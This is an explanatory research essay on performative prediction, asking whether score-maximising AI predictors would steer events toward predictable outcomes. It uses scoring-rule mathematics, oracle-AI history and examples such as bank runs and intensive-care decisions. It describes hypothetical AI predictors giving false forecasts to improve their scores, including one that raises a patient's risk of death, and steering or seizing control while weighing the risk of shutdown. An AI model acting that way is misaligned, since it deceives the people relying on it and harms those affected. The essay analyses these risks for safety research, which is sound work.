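# Whether powerful predictive AI would steer the world toward more predictable states

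## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Some forecasts change the events they describe. When a video platform's software predicts that a visitor will like a clip, the platform displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Traffic forecasts often have the opposite effect. A service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up.

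A forecaster in this position can improve its record by forecasting better or by shifting events towards ones that are easier to forecast. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, have asked whether a very capable system built for accurate prediction would do the second, and how far it would go. In the extreme case, it would simplify or take control of the world it has to predict. Hudson (2024) writes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". In the mild case, the system would slant some of its forecasts towards self-fulfilling answers.

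A *predictor* is any system whose outputs are predictions, whether or not it has a goal. Examples include a weather model and a large language model during *pretraining*, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text from a fixed collection. An *oracle* is an AI system that people use only to answer questions and that has no other way to act. A prediction's *score* measures how well it matched what happened. Engineers more often use *loss*, which is the same measure reversed, so a low loss means a high score. Training usually works by gradient descent, which adjusts the system in many small steps, each lowering the loss a little.

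A *performative prediction* is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the research, holds that a model's predictions do this whenever they concern people. That is slightly too strong, because a forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing, but people who pay for forecasts usually intend to use them.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

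Social scientists studied this problem long before anyone connected it with AI. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief true. His example is an invented bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money, which ruins it. He contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

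*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) adds a second condition, that at least some of the people involved must mistake the order of cause and effect and think the belief merely reflected the facts. People can easily make the same mistake about machines. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people interacted repeatedly with an AI system that predicted their behaviour. They did not know the rule behind the predictions, and the system never updated its predictions. The participants' behaviour nonetheless came to depend on which rule the system followed, and the system's accuracy rose because their behaviour had changed. An observer who looked only at the accuracy would have concluded that the system was good at predicting.

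An older question is whether a public forecast can ever be correct if people react to it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions made economic forecasting impossible. *Reflexive Prediction*, a later note by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, describes the endless regress behind this pessimism, in which the forecaster corrects for the public's reaction and the public then reacts to the corrected forecast. Suppose that a predicted lead keeps a candidate's supporters at home, so that the candidate's share of the vote will be 72 per cent minus one fifth of the share the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 72, the candidate gets 57.6. If the forecaster announces 57.6 instead, the candidate gets 60.5.

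In this example, announcing 60 ends the regress. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, proved that a number that comes true when announced exists under quite general conditions. Let $\hat{y}$ be the announced value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $R(\hat{y})$ the outcome that follows the announcement. A public forecast is correct if $R(\hat{y}) = \hat{y}$. At $\hat{y} = 0$ the difference $R(\hat{y}) - \hat{y}$ cannot be negative, since no outcome lies below 0, and at $\hat{y} = 1$ it cannot be positive, since no outcome lies above 1. If $R$ is continuous, meaning that small changes in the announcement never make the outcome jump, the difference must be zero somewhere from 0 to 1. Such a value is a fixed point of $R$, or in plainer terms a *self-fulfilling forecast*, one that is correct once it has been announced. Unlike Merton's prophecy,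 it need not start from a false belief.

The theorem establishes that a correct forecast exists but does not identify it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would need to know the whole response $R$, including how far the public will believe the forecast. The theorem also does not cover every setting. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in an economy under uncertainty a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. More recently, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a learning algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match the outcomes they help to cause. The algorithm needs only its own past forecasts and the outcomes that followed. The proof holds even if $R$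 is discontinuous, but the forecaster must be allowed to randomise.

The gap that matters for the argument about AI is that the 1954 theorem guarantees at least one self-fulfilling forecast, but there may be several. For example, a bank might fail 1 per cent of the time after a forecast of 1 per cent, half the time after a forecast of 50 per cent, and 99 per cent of the time after a forecast of 99 per cent. All three forecasts are honest and correct, but under squared error the middle one has an average loss of 0.25 and the other two have a loss of about 0.01. The score therefore favours forecasts that make the outcome nearly certain, and it is the same whether the bank is almost sure to survive or almost sure to fail.

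*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) says that a capable system could use its discretion in choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts to steer towards outcomes it favours. Perdomo notes that forecasts can match outcomes perfectly in the statistical sense and still explain none of the variation in them, while a forecaster willing to influence the outcomes could do much better. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) distinguishes the self-fulfilling forecast from the *score-maximising forecast*, which has the best expected score once the forecast's own effect on the outcome is counted. The two can differ, so a system that maximises its score may announce a forecast it does not believe.

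Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put the two ways of doing well into one equation. Let $L(m, W)$ be the expected loss of a model $m$ in a world $W$. Let $W_0$ be the world before anyone deploys the model, and $W_m$ the world after its forecasts have had their effect. Then

$$L(m, W_m) = L(m, W_0) + \big[L(m, W_m) - L(m, W_0)\big].$$

The first term on the right falls through *learning*, when the model gets better at predicting the world as it stands. The bracket falls through *steering*, when the forecasts move the world to a state where the model's errors are smaller. The equation is true by arithmetic alone and implies nothing about motives, so a video recommender can steer without having anything like a plan.

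### From oracles to steering

The idea that a question-answering machine might be dangerous entered the AI literature separately. People who worried about superintelligent systems often proposed building an "oracle", which would only answer questions and so, they argued, would need no goals. Yudkowsky (2008) rejected this in *Dreams of Friendliness*. Very few possible outputs are good answers to hard questions, so the machine has to choose lines of reasoning, decide what information to gather and, in Yudkowsky's picture, improve its own code. An oracle is therefore already a powerful optimiser, and acquiring information is one of its subgoals. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, goes further than Yudkowsky's post, suggesting that such an oracle might convert all the matter around it into computing hardware and kill everyone in the process.

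Yudkowsky's premise is easier to accept than the conclusion others drew from it. A program that proves theorems also searches an enormous space for a tiny target, but it searches only through possible proofs, not through ways of obtaining more computers. People disagree about whether a very capable oracle's search would stay within similar limits.

Seizing resources is a different danger from steering. With more computing power, an oracle forecasting a close election could model the voters better, but the voters themselves would be just as hard to predict. Steering would change the voters, for instance if the oracle announced a landslide and the losing side stayed home. In the equation, extra hardware affects the first term and steering affects the bracket. Yudkowsky's post mentions steering only in passing, with an image of a universe filled with tiny users who ask tiny questions and get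 quick answers that take little computation.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an oracle, such as physical isolation and limits on its goals, and the weaknesses of the people who read its answers. They concluded that an oracle is probably safer than an AI free to act. Hudson dates the concern that an oracle's predictions could alter outcomes to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gave an example in which a trusted system forecasts that a company's shares will collapse, traders act on the forecast, the company goes bankrupt, and the system earns full reward for accuracy. Some researchers still hope to build a safe oracle despite these warnings. Most recently, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but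 have no goals of its own.

Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", posted on LessWrong in October 2019, brought the worry that predictive AI might steer the world to a wider audience. A company is building a machine to predict whatever its customers ask about, and an employee fears that the forecasts will bring themselves about. An engineer replies that the machine only reduces prediction error. Later conversations describe separate ways the fear could still come true. One is through ordinary training. A self-fulfilling forecast produces little error, so training does little to correct it, and the machine can settle into such forecasts without any plan. Another is through *inner optimisers*, search processes with aims of their own that arise inside a trained model. The story compares them to traders in a prediction market, where people bet on events and a trader who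 can cause an event may profit by betting on it first. This second incentive need not make the world more predictable, since a trader gains most from events that rivals fail to foresee.

### The five premises

The case for expecting a powerful predictor to steer rests on five premises:

1. The score is better when outcomes are more certain.
2. The system's outputs can change outcomes.
3. The system picks its outputs in view of that effect.
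4. It cares about the score over a long enough span of time.
5. Steering is within its power and cheaper than predicting better.

The first is mathematical. Even a perfect forecaster scores worse on a fair coin than on a heavily weighted one, and Hudson notes that the standard scoring rules that reward honest probabilities all have this property. The second holds for almost any system that people consult, because they consult it in order to act on its answers. It does not hold during pretraining, because a prediction cannot change text that someone has already written.

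Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), a system that learned from independently produced answers continues, once in use, to behave as if its outputs had no effect on events. Hudson lists four ways a predictor could come to behave otherwise. First, it might search over possible predictions and compare their expected scores, because its designers built it to or because it learned to. Second, selection outside gradient descent, such as competition between firms, might favour predictors that steer. Third, a system trained only on historical data might generalise differently once it recognises that it can influence the outcome. Fourth, developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradient descent. The third possibility directly contradicts the 2019 paper, and the disagreement is empirical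 because it concerns how a trained system generalises to a situation absent from its training.

The fourth premise excludes *myopic* systems, which optimize only the score of the current prediction. The fifth concerns whether steering is worth the effort and the risk of failure, since a system that already predicts well has little left to gain from it.

The weak conclusion, that the system slants some of its forecasts, needs little more than the first three premises. Choosing between two announcements takes almost no effort, and the system is rewarded for the same forecast it slants, so even a myopic system could do it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) proposes a test for this kind of slant. The tester tells a model that its users will try to do whatever it predicts, asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be, and checks whether it leans towards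 simple experiments.

The strong conclusion, that the system takes control of its surroundings, needs all five, some of them in a stronger form. Taking control has drawbacks at first and mainly improves later forecasts, so the system must give weight to those forecasts or face a single, sufficiently important question about the distant future. It must also search over long plans, whereas the weak conclusion requires only that it compare a few possible answers. Finally, the benefit of control must outweigh the risk that people notice and switch the system off. A reader can therefore accept that predictors will slant their forecasts and still doubt that any of them would try to take over. A recommender that nudges its viewers is evidence for the first claim but only weak evidence for the second.

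## Why accuracy scores favour predictable outcomes

The first premise, that a predictor scores better when outcomes are more certain, holds for the scoring rules in common use. This is hard to avoid, because the feature that makes a rule reward honesty also makes it reward certainty. How far a forecaster would bend its forecasts to make outcomes more certain depends on the rule and on how strongly people react to the forecast.

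### Scores that reward honest probabilities

When a forecaster gives an event probability $p$, the *logarithmic score* is $\ln p$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-p)$ if it does not. A forecaster who is certain and right scores zero, the best possible score. A forecast of 0.9 scores −0.105 if the event happens and −2.303 if it does not, and a forecast of 1 scores minus infinity if the event does not happen. Large language models train on this score with the sign reversed. The *quadratic score*, or Brier score, is a loss equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. A forecast of 0.9 then loses 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and no forecast can lose more than 1.

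Both rules are *proper*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other announcement does worse. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the loss were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed an event had a 70 per cent chance would expect to lose 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by announcing that it was certain.

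The theory of scoring rules grew out of weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier's 1950 paper with the first rule designed so that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit it, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the modern definition, in 1956. One of McCarthy's stated assumptions was that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) observes that most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption. It is a safe assumption for storms, but a forecast of a bank run can help cause one.

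### The loss that learning cannot remove

Let $S(p, q)$ be the expected score of announcing $p$ when the true chance is $q$. It is a weighted average of two numbers, the score if the event happens and the score if it does not, so for a fixed announcement it is a straight line in $q$. Let $G(q) = S(q, q)$ be the expected score of an honest forecaster. Now suppose that $q$ is a blend of two other chances, $q = \lambda a + (1-\lambda) b$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Then

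$$G(q) = \lambda S(q, a) + (1-\lambda) S(q, b) \le \lambda G(a) + (1-\lambda) G(b).$$

The equality holds because $S$ is a straight line in the true chance. The inequality holds because the rule is proper, so when the true chance is $a$ or $b$, announcing $q$ cannot score better on average than announcing the true chance. A function with this property is *convex*, meaning its graph sags below the straight line between any two of its points. For example, a forecaster who faces a chance of 10 per cent half the time and 90 per cent the other half, and knows which applies each time, scores better on average than one who always faces 50 per cent. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) credits the result to a 1971 paper by Hendrickson and Buehler and calls it surprisingly simple to prove.

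The graph of $G$ also shows why designers cannot simply choose a rule without this feature. The straight line for a given announcement $p$ touches the curve at $p$ and lies below it everywhere else. The gap between them is the penalty for announcing $p$ when the true probability is different. If the curve were straight, there would be no gap, and a forecaster would lose nothing by misreporting. A strictly proper rule therefore needs a curve that bends everywhere, and the bend makes predictable outcomes more rewarding than uncertain ones.

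The *entropy* of the outcome is $-G$, the loss that even a perfect forecaster expects. For the logarithmic score, its unit is the nat, which means that the logarithms are natural.

| Chances of the two outcomes | Expected log loss (nats) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 90/10 | 0.325 | 0.09 |
| 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.0099 |

Learning cannot reduce the expected loss below these figures, but steering can, by moving an event from one row to another. Steering can also reduce the loss by much more than learning does. A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 60 per cent chance of landing heads has an expected loss of 0.714. Learning that the coin is fair reduces this by 0.020. Rigging the coin to land heads 99 times in 100, and forecasting accordingly, would reduce it by another 0.637.

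The figures depend on what the forecaster can find out. An election that is 50/50 for someone who reads the polls may be 90/10 for someone with better data, and gathering that data counts as learning. The floor is the loss that remains once the forecaster has all obtainable information, and it would make up most of a very capable predictor's remaining loss. A forecaster that predicts well can therefore still have much to gain from steering. For example, a perfect forecaster of fair coin tosses still loses 0.693 on every toss.

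An accuracy score may not favour predictable outcomes if it treats the two outcomes differently. The log and quadratic scores treat them alike, so an honest forecaster scores worst on average when the event has a 50% chance, and better as the chance approaches 0% or 100%. Convexity alone guarantees only that the best honest score is at one of those extremes. An asymmetric rule can give its best score when the event is certain to happen and its worst when the event is certain not to. Under such a rule, the forecaster gains by making the event more likely, which is a different incentive from making the world predictable.

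### Learning and steering

In its general form, the equation that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use to separate learning from steering can start from a world that an earlier model has already shaped:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a model, represented by the numbers that determine its predictions. $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises once people use the model. $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D})$ is the model's average loss on data from $\mathcal{D}$. The model $\phi$ is already in use and has shaped the data available now. $\mathrm{PR}(\theta)$, the *performative risk*, is the average loss that $\theta$ will have after its release.

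As before, the first term is the learning term and the bracket is the steering term. Engineers can calculate the learning term before release because it needs only today's data.

The two can conflict. In 2020 Hardt, Mendler-Dünner, Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic analysed a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70 per cent of the time while the model in use always forecasts 50 per cent, and each point above 50 in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the chance of heads. Under squared error, three candidate models score as follows.

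| Forecast of heads | True chance after release | Loss on today's data | Steering term | Loss after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.2100 | −0.0160 | 0.1940 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.2125 | −0.0250 | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.2278 | −0.0444 | 0.1833 |

Ordinary training on today's data produces the 70 per cent forecast, which already steers the outcome a little. The 75 per cent forecast is self-fulfilling. The 83.3 per cent forecast fits today's data worst of the three and overstates the chance of heads by almost seven points, but it maximises the score because its larger gain from steering outweighs its poorer fit.

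The size of the steering term depends on the baseline. If $\phi$ is the same model as $\theta$, the bracket is zero, however much that model has already changed the world. Comparing this month's model with an identical one from last month would therefore show no steering, even on a platform that has spent years making its viewers more predictable.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give an example of how a company might lower its loss through the second term. A video platform could reward creators for making consistent videos, so that each new video's popularity is easier to predict. They also show that the possible gain is small if the company has little *performative power*, their measure of how far its choices can change people's behaviour.

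Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, trace where such a gain would come from. Statisticians commonly divide a model's expected squared error into three parts. The *noise* $\sigma^2$ is the variation in behaviour that the available data do not explain. The *bias* is the model's systematic error, and the *variance* is the error that comes from having trained on a limited sample. Better methods and more data reduce bias and variance but leave the noise as it is. If a platform then nudges its users towards what it has predicted, the expected squared error becomes

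$$\tilde{\sigma}^2 + (\Delta + \text{bias})^2 + \text{variance},$$

where $\Delta$ is the average change in behaviour and $\tilde{\sigma}^2$ is the noise that remains after the nudging. The platform can gain in two ways. It can make people less variable, which lowers the noise, or it can shift their average behaviour to match a mistaken forecast, so that $\Delta$ cancels the bias.

Shmueli and Tafti illustrate this with an invented ride-sharing company that wants to sell risk scores to an insurer. The company predicts how often each driver will use its app while driving, then adjusts its notifications during the trial week until drivers behave as predicted. Some drivers it had rated as dangerous become dangerous. Shmueli and Tafti present no evidence that any company has done this. In their analysis, a very capable predictor, with almost no bias and a huge training sample, gains no accuracy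 from shifting average behaviour. Its remaining error is nearly all noise, so nudging people improves its accuracy only if it makes their behaviour more uniform.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* includes an example with several self-fulfilling forecasts. A newspaper's AI announces the chance $p$ of a run on a bank, and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true chance of a run is then

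$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the self-fulfilling forecasts. Between 0.6 and 0.9, readers overreact, and the true chance ends up higher than the announced one. Above 0.9, the true chance ends up lower. A forecaster who knows this formula would expect the following log scores for several announcements.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance | Expected log score |
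|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 0.086 | −0.301 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.325 |
| 0.973 | 0.937 | −0.252 |

Among the honest forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9 tie, so the score again doesn't depend on whether the bank survives. But the best score comes from announcing 0.973, which brings on a run and also overstates its likelihood. Compared with an honest 0.9, this announcement cuts the entropy of the outcome from 0.325 to 0.234, which outweighs the 0.018 loss added by the exaggeration.

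The score favours a run because of the particular formula that links the forecast to the chance of a run, not because of anything about banks. The most alarming forecast raises that chance to almost 95 per cent, but no forecast can lower it much below 8 per cent, so the forecaster can get closer to certainty by predicting a run. The best low forecast it can make is 5.5 per cent, which understates the danger. If readers were easier to calm than to frighten, the same score would favour saving the bank.

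The choice of scoring rule also matters. Under the quadratic score, announcing that a run is certain gives the lowest expected loss, 0.054, compared with 0.09 for either of the better honest forecasts. The logarithmic score discourages announcing certainty, because a forecaster who does so and is wrong has an infinite loss.

A designer might try to protect the bank by adding a small bonus to the score whenever the bank survives. Under the log score, a bonus of about 0.06 nats is enough to make a reassuring forecast the best one. Waghmare and Ziegel classify rules that differ only by such a bonus as equivalent, because it cannot change which forecast is best when forecasts have no effect on events. When forecasts do affect events, the bonus gives the forecaster a reason to steer toward a particular outcome, and the designer has to know in advance which outcome is good.

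### How far score-maximising forecasts stray

The bank is not a special case. The reason is easiest to see by starting from a self-fulfilling forecast and changing it slightly. An honest forecast is the best one for its own true chance, so a small exaggeration costs almost nothing, in the way that a step away from the top of a smooth hill loses almost no height. The exaggeration also moves the true chance a little, and this gain or loss is proportional to the size of the step. Writing $s_1$ for the score at that forecast if the event happens and $s_0$ for the score if it does not, the expected score changes at the rate

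$$f'(p)\,(s_1 - s_0),$$

where $f'(p)$ is how strongly the true chance responds to the announcement. Unless this product is zero, a small step in one direction or the other improves the score. At the bank, moving from 0.90 to 0.91 raises the true chance to 0.906 and the expected score from −0.325 to −0.311.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* formalises this reasoning in a theorem. If the response $f$ is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no forecast short of complete certainty is both self-fulfilling and score-maximising. Exceptions require a coincidence, such as a response that happens to be flat at exactly the right point, or a self-fulfilling forecast of exactly 50 per cent under a symmetrical rule. The paper also shows that weak influence does not guarantee honest forecasts. For every strictly proper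 rule, some responses dampen the effect of the forecast and have only one self-fulfilling forecast, yet a different forecast scores better.

The theorem concerns whether a forecast exactly equals the true chance, so even a tiny error would count as dishonest. Other results in the paper limit the size of the error. Suppose that raising the forecast by one percentage point never moves the true chance by more than $L$ points. For a yes-or-no question, the error of a score-maximising forecast is then at most $L/2$ under the quadratic score and at most about $0.22L$ under the logarithmic score. If $L$ is 0.2, these limits are 10 and about 4.5 percentage points. In the paper's simulations, some forecasts reached these limits for values of $L$ up to 0.5. The logarithmic score's advantage shrinks for rare events, where an error of less than a percentage point can mean forecasting one chance in a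 thousand when the true chance is one in a hundred.

For yes-or-no questions a designer can do better still. The proof in the paper relies on exponential scoring rules, one of which gives an expected score of

$$S(p, q) = e^{Kp}\left(\tfrac{1}{K} + q - p\right),$$

where $K$ is a number that the designer chooses. The rule is strictly proper, and the score-maximising forecast satisfies $p - f(p) = f'(p)/K$, so a large enough $K$ makes the error as small as anyone could wish. With $K = 100$, the forecaster in the bank example would announce 0.915, and the true chance would be 0.909.

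Under this rule, the penalty for a given misreport grows with the factor $e^{Kp}$, so at $K = 100$ it is about 17 million times greater near a chance of two thirds than near one half. A human expert would need stakes of millions of dollars for some questions and a few cents for others. An AI system trained on such a score might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. The paper proves that every rule with similarly small errors has this defect. An honest forecaster's expected score under the rule, $e^{Kq}/K$, also rises with the chance of the event, so the forecaster still brings about a run. It now describes the run accurately, but its incentive to cause one is stronger than under the log score, where honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 had the same expected score.

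With three or more possible outcomes, even this remedy is unavailable. For any given strength of influence, every proper rule allows errors of at least a certain size, and when the influence is weak, that size is at least proportional to its strength. Splitting the question into yes-or-no parts and adding up the scores does not help if the announced probabilities must sum to one, because the total is then another proper rule for the original question. Most questions that people would ask a powerful predictor have many possible answers, so this case is more relevant.

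The paper reports a simulation of typical errors in forecasts over five outcomes under the quadratic score. It used 1,000 random linear formulas, each of which turned any announced set of probabilities into a true set. Of the 1,000 runs, 52 were stopped because they took longer than two minutes, which left 948. The average distance between the score-maximising forecast and the truth was 0.100, which could mean overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The median was 0.076, and a quarter of the runs exceeded 0.138. Errors tended to be larger when the forecast had a stronger influence on the true probabilities (a correlation of 0.31) and when the self-fulfilling forecast was further from giving all five outcomes equal chances (0.41).

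The figures from this toy model are not estimates of how a real system would behave. In the simulation, declaring an outcome certain sets the true probabilities to an arbitrary new mixture, and few real forecasts have that much power over events. The simulated forecaster also has an exact model of how the probabilities respond to its announcements, and it searches for the best one. The third premise requires showing that an actual system would do the same. Other training and scoring procedures can produce different results. Under suitable conditions, repeated retraining on the outcomes of earlier forecasts settles on self-fulfilling forecasts, and Hudson's zero-sum scoring, in which several predictors compete, changes the incentive.

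### Grading only the avoidable loss

Every proper score splits the expected loss into two parts. One is the entropy of the outcome. The other is the *divergence*, the extra loss that comes from announcing something other than the true probabilities. With squared error, an announcement of $p$ when the truth is $q$ has an expected loss of

$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q),$$

where the first part is the divergence and the second the entropy. A forecaster gains from steering towards certainty because the second part counts against it. An obvious repair is to grade the first part alone.

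If this were possible, all three honest forecasts at the bank would have a loss of zero, including the one at 0.6, and the announcement of 0.973 would have a positive loss. The forecaster would have no reason to exaggerate or to prefer one honest forecast to another. Whether the bank survived would then depend on which honest forecast the forecaster happened to choose.

However, the grader has to know $q$, and Boeken and colleagues point out that someone who already has the true probabilities does not need a forecast. Substituting the forecaster's announced probability, $p$, does not work either. Suppose the grader takes the log loss and subtracts the entropy implied by $p$. The expected result is $(p - q)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero for an honest forecast but negative, and therefore better, for any announcement between 50 per cent and the truth. A forecaster who believed in a 70 per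 cent chance would do better to announce 60, because this makes the question look harder and so increases the amount subtracted from the loss.

A third possibility is to estimate the entropy from outcomes. One outcome is not enough. For a fixed announcement, the expected value of any grade based on a single outcome is a straight line in $q$, and $q(1-q)$ is a curve. Two outcomes under the same forecast are enough, because the frequency with which they disagree shows how uncertain the event is. Boeken and colleagues give an estimator for squared error. If an event happens in a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ cases that all received the forecast $p$, the loss is

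$$(\hat{p} - p)^2 - \frac{\hat{p}(1 - \hat{p})}{n - 1}.$$

If an event is forecast at 0.9 in each of two cases, the loss is 0.01 if it happens both times, −0.09 if it happens once, and 0.81 if it never happens. When the true chance is 0.9, the average loss is zero. An honest forecast of 0.5 for a fair coin also has an average loss of zero, so the forecaster gains nothing by preferring the event that is easier to predict. The method requires that a correct forecast exists, and one may not exist when people react against the forecast they hear.

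Even where the estimate is available, using it removes the score's reward for being better informed. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who announces 30 per cent every morning has no avoidable loss over the year, and neither does one who correctly identifies every wet day in advance. An ordinary score would strongly favour the second forecaster. To preserve that advantage, the grader would have to know what each forecaster could have found out, which is again the kind of knowledge that people consult forecasters to obtain.

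The estimator suits a platform that makes the same forecast for thousands of similar users and then records what each of them does, but it does not suit a question such as whether a particular bank will fail this month. The bank either fails or survives, and its likelihood of failure can't be estimated from similar cases because there is no second bank in the same position, with the same depositors reading the same forecast.

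## Forecasts that sway a choice between actions

People often want a forecast because they have to choose between actions, such as two treatments or two job candidates. They naturally ask what would happen if they took each action, then take the one that looks better. The answers are called *conditional forecasts*. A predictor has more influence here than almost anywhere else, because the user has decided in advance to act on its answers.

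### Asking about each action separately

Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. No forecast for these patients can be correct, because 90 per cent die if the forecast is 70 per cent or less, and 20 per cent die if it is higher. The forecasts of a system in ordinary training would swing back and forth across the threshold. A system that maximised its score would forecast exactly 70 per cent, which is as close as it can get to 90 without triggering the care that would save most of the patients.

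Conditional forecasts appear to solve this. The correct answers are 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it, and they stay correct whatever the unit decides. The forecast affects the patient only through the staff's decision, so once the question specifies that decision, the forecast can't change the outcome. Boeken and colleagues call such a question *forecast-invariant*. They prove that if one knows only which things can affect which, and not how, forecast-invariance is the only condition that guarantees a correct forecast exists. The condition would fail if a patient overheard a grim forecast and lost the will to recover, because the forecast would then affect the outcome other than through the staff's decision.

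### The forecast that nobody can grade

The unit can treat the patient in only one of the two ways, so one of the two forecasts can never be checked. If the predictor answers honestly, the unit gives the extra care, the patient has a 20 per cent chance of dying, and the expected log loss is 0.500. Suppose the predictor instead says that extra care would raise the chance of death above 90 per cent. The unit then withholds the care, and the predictor's honest forecast of a 90 per cent chance of death without it has an expected loss of only 0.325. The false forecast improves the predictor's expected score and makes the patient four and a half times as likely to die.

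Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in a 2010 paper, *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, with an example that Hudson repeats. A user wants outcome 1, which has a 50 per cent chance under action 1 and a 25 per cent chance under action 2. The table adds a third strategy to the two in the example.

| Forecast for action 1 | Forecast for action 2 | User's choice | Expected log score |
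|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | Action 1 | −0.693 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | Action 2 | −0.562 |
| 50% (true) | 51% (false) | Action 2 | −0.703 |

The predictor does best by understating action 1. Overstating action 2 would lead the user to the same choice, but the outcome would then expose the error. The predictor had to give up a little accuracy to steer in the bank example, but it gives up none here, because its only false forecast is for the action the user doesn't take, and nobody can check that forecast. An auditor who compared the graded forecasts with the outcomes would find them perfectly calibrated.

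Othman and Sandholm proved that no *symmetric* scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, removes the predictor's incentive to lie if the user always takes the action that looks best. Honest forecasts score worst at 50/50 under such a rule, so a user who prefers a 50 per cent chance of success to a 25 per cent chance wants the action on which the predictor scores worse. Their interests conflict when the better action has a less certain outcome than the alternative. If one action has a 95 per cent chance of success and the other 60 per cent, the predictor has no reason to lie.

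What users already know also limits how false a forecast can be and still be believed. Few doctors would believe that extra care is deadly. But people consult a powerful predictor mainly about actions whose effects they can't judge, so a false forecast about those actions would be hard to spot.

One solution is to drop symmetry and reward the predictor for good outcomes. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that rewarding the predictor in proportion to the user's *utility*, a number for how good the outcome is, leads it to recommend the best action. Boeken and colleagues add that if this reward is combined with a suitably scaled proper score, the predictor also does best by announcing correct forecasts. The scale matters because too large a score can outweigh the utility. Suppose outcome 1 is worth one point and the designer adds the full log score. An action with a 50 per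 cent chance of outcome 1 then earns 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, while an action with a 1 per cent chance earns 0.01 − 0.056 = −0.046, so the predictor would still prefer near-certain failure. If the log score is given half weight, the predictor prefers the action with the 50 per cent chance.

Hudson objects that the designer has to specify what the user values, which is one of the hardest parts of AI alignment. The method can also fail if an outcome changes the user's values or their ability to report them. A predictor that is rewarded when the user reports being satisfied has an incentive to bring about that report by any available means.

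### Giving every action a chance

A second solution keeps the accuracy score but changes how the user chooses. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) considers a manager who must hire one of two developers and pays experts for improving the current forecasts. The forecasts give developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and developer B 80 per cent. An expert believes the correct figures are 70 and 80. If the expert reports this, the manager hires B, for whom the forecast was already correct, and pays the expert nothing. If the expert pretends that B is incompetent, the manager hires A and pays for the improvement from 60 to 70. The expert thus steers the manager towards the action it knows more about than others do, even though that action is the less predictable of the two.

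Their remedy is to choose at random, with some chance for every action, and to divide the score by the chance of the action taken. Let $d_a$ be the probability that the user takes action $a$, $p_a$ the forecast for it, $q_a$ the truth and $s$ a proper score. The expected total is

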